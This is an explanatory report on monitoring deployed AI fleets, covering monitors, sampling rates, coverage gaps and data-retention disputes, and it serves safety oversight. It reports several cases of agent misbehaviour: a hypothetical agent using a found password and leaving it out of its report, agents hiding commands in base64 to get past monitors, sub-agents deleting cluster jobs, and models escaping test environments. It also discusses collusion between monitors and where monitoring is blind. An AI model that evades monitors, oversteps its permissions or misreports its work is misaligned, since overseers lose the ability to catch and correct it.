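# Monitoring Fleets of AI Systems After Deployment

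## What a fleet of AI systems is and how it is monitored after release

A fleet is all the AI systems an organisation is running, whether they are copies of one model or different models. Fleet monitoring means watching these systems while they are in use to find when they do something wrong, harmful or forbidden. Large organisations now run thousands to millions of AI sessions at once, far more than their staff could read, so software does most of the monitoring and people review a small selection of what it flags.

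An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context (the text it works from). Instances of the same model share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but they do not ordinarily share context. A weakness in the weights is therefore present in every instance, while a strange document or badly worded request may cause errors in one instance without affecting the others.

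### One task from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly test has started failing and fix it. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and take many steps in a row without a person directing each one. The request starts a new instance of the agent, which opens some files, runs the test, changes a few lines and runs the test again. It then needs to restart a database but lacks permission. It searches the project, finds a password left in a configuration file and uses it to restart the database, and the test passes. In its closing message, the agent tells the engineer that the test works again but doesn't mention using the password.

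The company keeps a transcript, which is the stored record of the text that went into the model, the text that came out, and the tools it used. Some hours later, a monitor reads the transcript. A monitor is an automated system, often itself a language model, with instructions about what to look for. This one adds a flag, marking the step with the password as suspicious. The flag doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong, since the team may well allow its agents to use that password. The next stage is human review, in which someone reads what came before and after the step, perhaps asks the engineer, and decides what to do. If the reviewer decides that the agent overstepped, the team changes the password, checks whether the restart interrupted anybody's work, and searches other transcripts for the same behaviour.

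The engineer could have scrolled through the record of a single instance, but the company runs a hundred thousand, so it has to choose which transcripts the monitor reads and then which flags a person should review.

### Customers, staff and inventories

A developer that serves a model to customers may have an enormous fleet but limited freedom to inspect it, because customers' conversations contain private matters and reading them to check on the model can be intrusive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this conflict between monitoring and privacy among the barriers to monitoring. The conflict is less severe when a developer's own staff use its models for coding and research, because the company owns the work and keeps the records.

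A different kind of fleet is the set of models that a hospital group, ministry or bank uses. It may contain dozens of different models, some built in-house, some bought and some included in ordinary office software. Even listing them all takes effort. Rao and colleagues quote a complaint about "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

Published data on how well monitoring performs come mostly from two developers of large language models, OpenAI and Anthropic, and cover their internal use and test runs. For customer use, Rao and colleagues cite studies that describe in aggregate what people do with a chatbot, rather than how much misconduct a monitor catches. Their report also collects the difficulties practitioners have with inventories but gives no rates.

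Figures from one kind of deployment may not carry over to another, partly because the same model can run with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models come with automated checks that block prohibited hacking in real time, while outside testers and some early partners receive models with those checks reduced. Test runs are the furthest from ordinary use and fall outside deployment as NIST defines it, which begins when a system enters at least partial working operation. They can still do harm outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured an outside test environment.

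### The usual pipeline

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a working pipeline for monitoring the model as the company's own staff used it. The stages are general enough to serve as a template for other deployments.

Monitoring starts with recording activity. Anthropic logged all its reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) and most of its test runs so that investigators could go back to them later, even though this monitoring pipeline did not read them. Because reading records costs money, the company then had to choose which ones to read. It sampled different kinds of traffic at different rates, more heavily where agents were using tools to act.

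Two monitors read the transcripts. The first received only what the model wrote, including its written reasoning. Anything it flagged went to the second, which also received the prompts (the instructions and material the model was working from). This arrangement makes sense when transcripts are long, because the shorter reading can be used to choose what gets the longer one.

Any monitor that reads a lot of harmless work will raise false alarms, so a filter has to reduce their number before people review the flags. Anthropic's filter removed flags caused by common sources of error. A summarising tool then condensed the remaining flags in layers to identify the most worrying actions, and researchers read a selection of the transcripts and passed on the serious ones. Reviewers can also mistake correct flags for false positives. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened in a related process,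 when people vetted the environments used to train models, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Response is the least mechanical stage. Staff reported the problem on the company's internal messaging system and weighed how much effort it deserved. A major problem might get a task force, while a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm would get less. Anthropic expected to follow an investigation, where appropriate, by undoing the action, searching for similar ones and patching the security hole, and later by changing how it trains its models.

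People also find problems without these methods. Colleagues come across bad code while working on something nearby, and customers complain by email, on social media or with the thumbs-down button in the app. Anthropic also counts these discoveries as monitoring, and they may matter a good deal for a fleet that serves customers.

### Reading afterwards or blocking beforehand

The pipeline above is offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads about an action only after it has happened. In the example, the database had restarted hours before the flag. Blocking puts a check between the model and the tool, which can stop an action before it happens.

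The obvious way to check an agent's actions is to have a person approve them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic then automated the check for customers. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, each tool call (the model's request to run a tool) now passes through a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a stricter version for its test environments. If that classifier detects an attempt to break out, it stops the tool call, ends the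 task and alerts a human.

A check that can block an action must be quick and can use only the run so far, and its false alarms interrupt someone's work. An offline monitor can analyze the whole run more slowly, and its false alarms take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. For example, a classifier that looks for destructive commands might well miss the agent with the password, because restarting a database is ordinary and the problem is where the agent got the password, many steps earlier. Some designs fall in between, such as the monitor OpenAI built for long-running agents, which follows the entire run and can pause it for the user to inspect.

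Whether offline monitoring is suitable depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. Anthropic considers it suitable for actions whose consequences staff can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of learning that the model takes such actions, but unsuitable for irreversible actions.

Learning from an attack can be especially valuable in a fleet, since one discovery may lead to a repair in every copy. Anthropic also makes an argument from probability. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to attack its owner and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), or about 44% for three opportunities, falling towards 37% as *n* grows. So even at this value of *p*, a model with three or more opportunities is more likely to attack either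 never or at least twice than exactly once, and a second attack gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

The assumption that attacks are independent of one another is weak. Anthropic itself makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones, and the assumption would also fail if copies of the model coordinated. A second chance to catch an attack also helps little if the monitor has a blind spot that covers both attempts.

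### Why testing before release does not suffice

Developers test their models before release, and good tests can catch many faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If a model does something harmful once in a million tasks, a test of ten thousand tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a fleet that handles a million tasks a day will do it about once a day.

Real use also differs in kind from a test. Users combine tools, documents and requests in ways no tester thought of. Rao and colleagues point out that a model may respond differently to the same input each time. They also cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

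Agents are harder to test before release than systems that give single answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing many-step behaviour also costs so much more than testing single answers that, in their view, most organisations cannot afford reliable coverage. They conclude that people must oversee agents while the agents run, but much of their paper documents how hard that is, because steps arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They recommend better support for the people overseeing agents. An operator with a very large fleet could also conclude from the same facts that a machine should review the steps first.

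There is some direct evidence that using a model reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Anthropic examined the question deliberately, using a model trained to misbehave only under certain plausible conditions. Its pre-release audit did not detect the model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. One constructed model is weak evidence, and Anthropic says its audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind, but the case shows how a fault can appear only in situations that testers do not try.

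### What NIST found

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues as AI 800-4 in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation carried out the study. The center's staff began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, then held three online workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. They expanded their reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

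The result is a set of six monitoring categories. The right-hand column below applies each to the coding agent.

| Category | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the agent's repairs succeed as often as they did last month? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do all the machines respond, and do they all write logs? |
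| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Can the engineer tell from the closing message what the agent did? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Did a planted file direct the agent to the password? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Do the company's rules let an agent restart this database? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do harms too slight for one user to report add up across thousands? |

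The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. They put the detection of deceptive behaviour under security, so a monitor that looks for misconduct by the model belongs mainly there.

The report's main finding is that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" are still at an early stage. Participants wanted standards to monitor against, were often unsure what to measure, and did not always know what should happen after an anomaly was found. They also questioned basic terms, asking how monitoring differs from an audit and whether "continuous" monitoring is literally continuous. Remarks at a workshop cannot show how common a difficulty is, and the literature search stopped in June 2025, before the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts described above. The report is more useful as a list of open questions, several of which anyone building a pipeline has to answer.

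Monitoring a fleet depends partly on coverage, the share of the fleet's activity that the organisation records and makes available for monitoring. Coverage falls when logs are scattered across many machines. Monitoring also depends on the sampling rate, the share of covered transcripts that a monitor or a person reads. Cost limits this rate, and workshop participants thought long agent tasks were especially expensive to monitor. Rao and colleagues found no settled view on how often to review, or on whether reviews should follow a schedule or respond to events. The number of cases each reviewer can handle is a further limit, since a system can spread to new users faster than a company can hire and train people to watch it. The organisation also needs to check what share of bad cases a monitor catches. This requires transcripts for which the right answers are already known, and after release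 those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

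## How much of a fleet is observed

Coverage is the share of a fleet's activity that an organisation records and makes available for monitoring. It limits what every later stage of the pipeline can find, because a monitor can't read a transcript that was never recorded.

The observed share of a fleet depends on whether the organisation measures it in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), sessions, users or separate systems. The same fleet can look almost fully observed by one measure and barely observed by another.

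### One fleet, five figures

Suppose a company's 5,000 employees run 100,000 agent sessions a day. In 98,000 routine sessions, the agent can only edit files in its own folder. In the other 2,000, which are risky, it can change live systems or delete other people's data. Most staff use the company's standard setup, which stores every transcript. Fifty engineers have built nine setups of their own, which store nothing, and they run 1,000 of the risky sessions on them. A routine session uses about 10,000 tokens, and a risky one uses about a million.

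| What the company counts | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| Users | 5,000 | 4,950 | 99% |
| Tokens | 2.98 billion | 1.98 billion | 66% |
| Risky sessions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Setups | 10 | 1 | 10% |

If faults happen only in risky sessions, even a monitor that never makes a mistake would miss about half of the faults, although the company could truthfully say that it covers 99% of sessions.

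More generally, let *u* be the uncovered share of all sessions and *r* the risky share. If *u* is less than *r*, the worst case is that every uncovered session is risky, and the company covers only 1 − *u*/*r* of the risky sessions. If *u* is at least *r*, the company covers none of them in the worst case. In the example, the worst-case coverage is 1 − 1%/2%, or 50%. If the uncovered sessions were a random sample of the fleet, the company would expect to cover 99% of the risky sessions.

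Unmonitored sessions are unlikely to be a random sample, because logging is usually built into the standard tools, and people who don't use those tools often have unusual tasks and permissions. An organisation can report coverage separately for each level of access, so that a large number of harmless sessions doesn't hide a gap among the dangerous ones.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

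In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was using its most powerful models, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor runs offline and receives the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, every tool call it made, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human review within 30 minutes. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI had used the system for five months to monitor tens of millions of transcripts. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, and OpenAI passed them to its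 safety oversight and security incident teams.

Since "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one transcript in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. The rate for ordinary work was even lower, because many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour.

The misbehaviour OpenAI found was mostly practical. Agents encoded commands in base64, a format that hides their plain text, to get past monitors. Some called other versions of themselves to avoid a restriction, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. In one odd case, an automated loop prompted an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began answering with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. A reader of the announcement thought it looked more like a serious attempt to make the questions stop, and the transcript alone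 may not be enough to tell who is right.

The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to extend the monitor to them. How much this gap matters depends on what people do with those setups. In the worst case, where all of the unmonitored traffic is risky, the monitor would still cover at least 99% of risky sessions if they make up 10% of coding traffic, but could miss up to half if they make up only 0.2%.

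OpenAI's 99.9% is a share of its internal coding traffic, so it doesn't show how much of its customers' use OpenAI observes. An empty top level also doesn't prove that no agent schemed, because the monitor could have missed it. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that staff reported separately, but this is a fairly easy test.

### A model that watches its own kind

The announcement drew the obvious objection that the monitor, OpenAI's latest model, may be the same model that runs the agents. OpenAI monitors those agents because it doesn't fully trust them. If the model began to scheme, it might not flag its own copies. This would be a common-cause failure, in which many items fail at once because they share a part, in this case the weights.

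The OpenAI researcher who presented the work agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. The researcher still thought the most powerful models were the best monitors for now, and added that several monitors, including older models, read every transcript. The researcher also pointed to the misbehaviour OpenAI was seeing, which was mainly an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. An agent with that fault has no obvious reason to protect its copies. The researcher also argued that current models have little control over their written reasoning, so a monitor would probably see a model planning to evade it.

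This reply is reasonable if the fault is overeagerness. It is weaker if the fault is scheming, because much of what OpenAI knows about its agents' motives comes from monitors that might be scheming too. Using older models as monitors helps only in part. Their weights differ from the newest model's, but the same company trained them, probably with overlapping data and methods. A smaller model distilled from the newest one (trained to imitate it) might inherit its faults directly.

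Another reader worried that future models would learn from the published coverage figure how closely OpenAI was watching them. The researcher thought it more important to make monitoring an industry norm. Anthropic has been more guarded about its weak points. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company left specific weaknesses out of the public version of its risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

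### What Anthropic sees of its own agents

The Risk Report is a 186-page account of the dangers Anthropic's models pose, covering February to July 2026. According to rud.is's summary of the report, roughly half the tokens from agent scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) reach the more thorough of Anthropic's two internal monitors, which reads prompts as well as outputs. Coverage otherwise depends largely on sampling rates, which differ by type of traffic.

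This half is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 99.9%, because Anthropic's figure counts tokens that reach one particular monitor, while OpenAI's counts coding traffic that gets any monitoring. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring but logs most of it. The logged traffic is covered in the sense that investigators could go back to it, but no monitor routinely checks it.

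Some agent use falls outside Anthropic's monitoring. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic says that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. thezvi objects that a monitoring system should have no completely safe zones, and suggests giving every output at least a small random chance of being read. Such sampling would catch few individual faults, but a model could no longer be sure that any particular output would go unread.

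At the end of August, Anthropic said it had expanded offline monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### Agents that nobody logged

One incident in the Risk Report shows how such a gap arises. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use. According to rud.is, this employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revised led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster.

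Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no transcript to check. The missing transcript also delayed the discovery of the agents.

Counting users can also give a misleading picture of coverage. One unlogged employee is a tiny share of a workforce, but in this case that employee's agent could start other agents that were also unlogged and had access to the same cluster. The fault came to light only because it was conspicuous. A sub-agent that had copied a file and left the jobs alone might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says blocking controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. Its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

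### Eleven months of contractor traffic

A much larger gap involved contractors hired by outside vendors to talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this gap, which the Risk Report disclosed. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on the feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

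The cause was a single setting, intended for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers flagged. A sudden fall in blocked requests might ordinarily prompt someone to check the log, but here the log was empty too, much as it would be if the classifiers had flagged nothing.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it later used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had content that could have served either harmless or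 harmful purposes.

The review gives some reassurance about what the contractors did, but it depends on what Sonnet 5 flagged. By reading the flagged transcripts, staff could correct the model's false alarms but not find what it had missed. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take sustained work.

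According to The Next Web, Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The platforms were missing from the total against which coverage is measured, so no coverage figure calculated at the time would have revealed the omission. Anthropic has since revised its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

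### Searching for the right records

An organisation that keeps its transcripts must still find the relevant ones. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three break-ins, which it reported at the end of the month. But Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

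Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before, including everything from its Frontier Red Team. These were mainly records of testing, so the figures don't describe ordinary deployment. But any large fleet would present the same difficulty, because a claim to have scanned every relevant transcript is only as reliable as the method for deciding which ones are relevant.

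In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked what time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. An outsider needs those answers to interpret the count, because three incidents in all of a company's testing would mean something quite different from three in the part it searched.

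### Why customers are harder to observe

A developer that isn't monitoring some of its own agents can usually extend its logging to cover them, but its contracts may prevent it from logging what customers do. Many businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Automated checks can still run while a request is being processed, but offline monitors and investigators have no transcript to read afterwards.

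Consumers have different terms. *Claude users must now opt out to keep their chats out* (The Decoder, August 2025) reported that Anthropic would keep the chats of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for up to five years if they allowed training on them, and for 30 days if they didn't. These terms didn't apply to business customers. So a developer may be able to review years of past chats in one part of its fleet and none in another.

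Checking each request as it arrives also misses misuse split into harmless-looking requests. An attacker might ask one session to list the software a company uses, another to explain an error message, and a third, from a different account, to write a program that copies files. A system administrator could have good reason to make any of these requests.

Considering an account's requests together can give much stronger evidence of an attack than considering each one separately. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such request raises the probability of an attack to about one in 50,000, which is far too low to act on, and a system that keeps no record of earlier requests never gets beyond that figure. Fifteen such requests from the same account, if each counts as independent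 evidence, multiply the odds by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and raise the probability to about 25%. The true figure would be lower because the requests wouldn't be independent, since a legitimate security tester also tends to ask many similar questions in a row.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

Developers can learn about customers' use less intrusively by studying it in aggregate. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows staff descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

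Clio begins with a sample of conversations. A language model writes a short summary of some aspect of each one, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Another program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard clustering method then groups summaries with similar embeddings. "Fix a fault in a web page" and "correct the layout of a site" would probably end up in the same group even though they share few words.

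Next, a model reads some of the summaries in each group, compares them with summaries from outside the group, and writes a title and description. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, because a description of a very small group might identify someone. A model also checks the descriptions for remaining private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can browse from "software development" down to particular kinds of task.

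Analyzing many conversations together can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Anthropic reported finding a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordinated activity did, and the company removed the accounts.

Clio's design seriously limits its use for monitoring a fleet. Its minimum group size protects privacy by removing rare cases, which may well include the worst misuse. Clio would either remove one person's attempt to build a weapon along with its small group or place it in a larger group with a bland title. The summaries can also contain errors, and they lose detail at every stage. A summary of what the user requested may omit what the agent did along the way, such as using someone else's password. Clio can show that many people use a model for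 database repairs, but it wasn't built to measure how often the model oversteps while making them.

It also needs conversations to analyse, so it can't cover customers whose data the developer has already deleted. It may still affect people's privacy even if no employee reads the conversations, because a machine processes everything in the sample.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

In June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. It required prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offered these models, including other companies' cloud services. Anthropic would then delete this data automatically unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

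Anthropic's main argument, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across multiple sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. It adds that thieves sometimes use customers' stolen credentials, and that this is hard to detect without looking for abnormal behaviour in the traffic. This second argument appeals to the customer's own interest. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

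"Several" is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how much the method adds. A customer deciding whether the policy was worth it would want to know how many attacks Anthropic caught in total, and how many of those it would have missed with a shorter period or none.

Customers had substantial objections. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated. Forrester also complains that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, without any real public governance. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, among the objections. A bank or hospital might have promised its own clients that no outside company would store their information. Any stored copy also creates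 a new risk, because someone could steal it or a court could demand it.

Competition gave customers more leverage. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had called the policy a business risk, particularly if rivals offered zero retention, and that OpenAI announced its own version in August. OpenAI has also begun testing private inference, which would hide customers' prompts and responses from the company even during processing. If private inference becomes common, developers will have even less to monitor.

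In November 2026, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported the early release of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers must still keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, but they keep them in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer receives details of the transcripts and decides how to respond, while Anthropic can't see the data.

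This preserves coverage while taking human review away from the developer. It should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. It seems less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, because the customer would receive both a warning and the evidence. Anthropic would know that an alert had fired, but it couldn't read the transcript to check whether the alert was false. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect requests that an attacker spreads across several companies' accounts.

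Pragya (2026), in *Anthropic data retention policy changed*, reports that the new system doesn't apply to non-enterprise customers, who remained under the June policy. During the transition, Anthropic offered eligible businesses temporary zero retention for their own internal applications, so some traffic from its most capable public models could go unrecorded.

Thirty days is also short compared with the time some faults have taken to surface. The contractor gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic could review the whole period only because it still had the transcripts. Under a 30-day limit, it would have lost roughly the first ten months of them. A month of records lets a developer connect the steps of a recent attack, but if it discovers a fault late, most of the evidence may already have been deleted.

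## Which records to sample, and how many

An organisation that keeps its transcripts still has to choose which ones its monitors will read. The best choice depends on whether it wants to find bad cases or estimate how common they are. To find bad cases, it should read the kinds of transcript where they are most frequent. An estimate also requires reading transcripts that probably contain none, because otherwise the organisation has no evidence about most of its fleet.

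Suppose a company's fleet produces a million transcripts a week. In 100,000 of them, the agent can change live systems, and 1% of these contain a fault. The other 900,000 come from routine work, and 0.1% of those contain a fault. The risky work therefore has 1,000 faults and the routine work has 900, but the company doesn't know either number. It can read 10,000 transcripts.

If the company only wants to find faults, it should use all its reads on the risky work, where it will find about 100. But it will learn nothing about the routine work, where nearly half of the faults are. If it wants the most precise estimate of the total, it should follow a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The rule gives each group a number of reads proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is a prior guess at its fault rate. With good guesses, the company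 would read about 2,600 risky transcripts and 7,400 routine ones. It would find only about 33 faults, but it could estimate the total at around 1,900, give or take 750.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from testing, purely to find bad cases. Anthropic says an initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. The break-ins took place in seven runs. If each run left one transcript, a random 0.2% of the 481 million would have had only a 1.4% chance of including any of them, so targeting was clearly the better method. But the search reveals little about faults that don't involve the internet. Anthropic would need a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts to estimate how many break-ins the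 initial scan missed.

### Anthropic's rates for internal traffic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the rates at which the company was sampling its staff's AI use in mid-July. rud.is tabulates them, and thezvi's condensed version of the same passage agrees with the table. The rates apply to most internal users and differ between the pipeline's two monitors. Only the full-context monitor receives the prompts. Extended thinking is a chain of thought the model writes before it answers.

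| Monitor | Kind of internal traffic | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only (Claude Opus 4.6) | Outputs with extended thinking from the most common agent scaffolds | All |
| Output-only (Claude Opus 4.6) | Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Full-context (Claude Opus 4.8) | Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% |
| Full-context (Claude Opus 4.8) | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
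| Full-context (Claude Opus 4.8) | All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

The five rates don't form a single scale, because the same transcript may be eligible for both monitors. The full-context monitor also reads everything the output-only monitor flags, so a bad transcript's chance of reaching it can be well above the rate in the table. Suppose a bad transcript is eligible for both the 5% draw and the 0.2% draw, and the output-only monitor flags half of the bad transcripts it reads. The transcript then has a 2.5% chance of reaching the full-context monitor through a flag and a 0.2% chance of reaching it directly, or about 2.7% in total. If the fault is visible only in the prompt, for example because the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a document, the output-only monitor is unlikely to flag the transcript, and the total chance falls towards 0.2%.

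rud.is reports that all the cyber test incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is plausible for Anthropic's own pre-release tests. It is harder to see how it could apply to the tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran, which don't sound like internal traffic. If the claim is right, it shows a weakness in sorting traffic mainly by scaffold. A cyber evaluation with an unusual scaffold would land in the "other" category, although few things a company does with a model are riskier.

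At the end of August, Anthropic announced wider offline monitoring. It also disclosed that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. By the time of the announcement, it had run monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The rates in the table may therefore be out of date, and outsiders can't tell by how much because the announcement gives no new percentages.

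Outside review hasn't settled the matter either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, so they didn't check the stated rates against Anthropic's logs.

### The chance of catching at least one fault

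How good is a rate of 25% or 0.2%? It depends on how many bad transcripts there are to catch. Consider one of them. The monitor reads it with probability *r*, the sampling rate, and if it does, flags it with probability *s*, the sensitivity. The chance of catching this transcript is therefore *rs*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *rs*. If there are *k* bad transcripts and each is caught or missed independently, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *rs*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is

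1 − (1 − *rs*)^*k*.

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for *k* gives *k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *rs*), or about 3/(*rs*) when *rs* is small. The table shows how many bad transcripts a fleet must produce for the monitor to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Sampling rate | Perfect monitor (*s* = 1) | Monitor that misses half (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 11 | 23 |
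| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 29,956 |

A sampling rate of 0.2% is adequate for a bad habit that shows up in thousands of transcripts a week. If an agent does something only ten times, even a perfect monitor has a 2% chance of detecting it at that rate. Only the product *rs* matters in the formula, so a company can make up for a mediocre monitor by reading more transcripts, until it is reading all of them.

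In the formula, *s* should be the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, including the filters and summaries between the monitor and the reviewer. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach human review. An outsider can therefore use Anthropic's *r* but has to guess *s*.

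The rates appear to apply to individual model calls, and an agent's run consists of many calls. Suppose a run contains 300 calls and the company samples each one independently at 0.2%. The chance that the monitor reads at least one call is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. This helps only if the call it reads contains evidence of the fault. With the full-context monitor, it often will, because the prompt for a late call usually repeats much of what happened earlier. That may be why about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach this monitor, even though its highest rate is 25%. The monitor is much less likely to see a fault in the last step of a run, because no later prompt repeats it.

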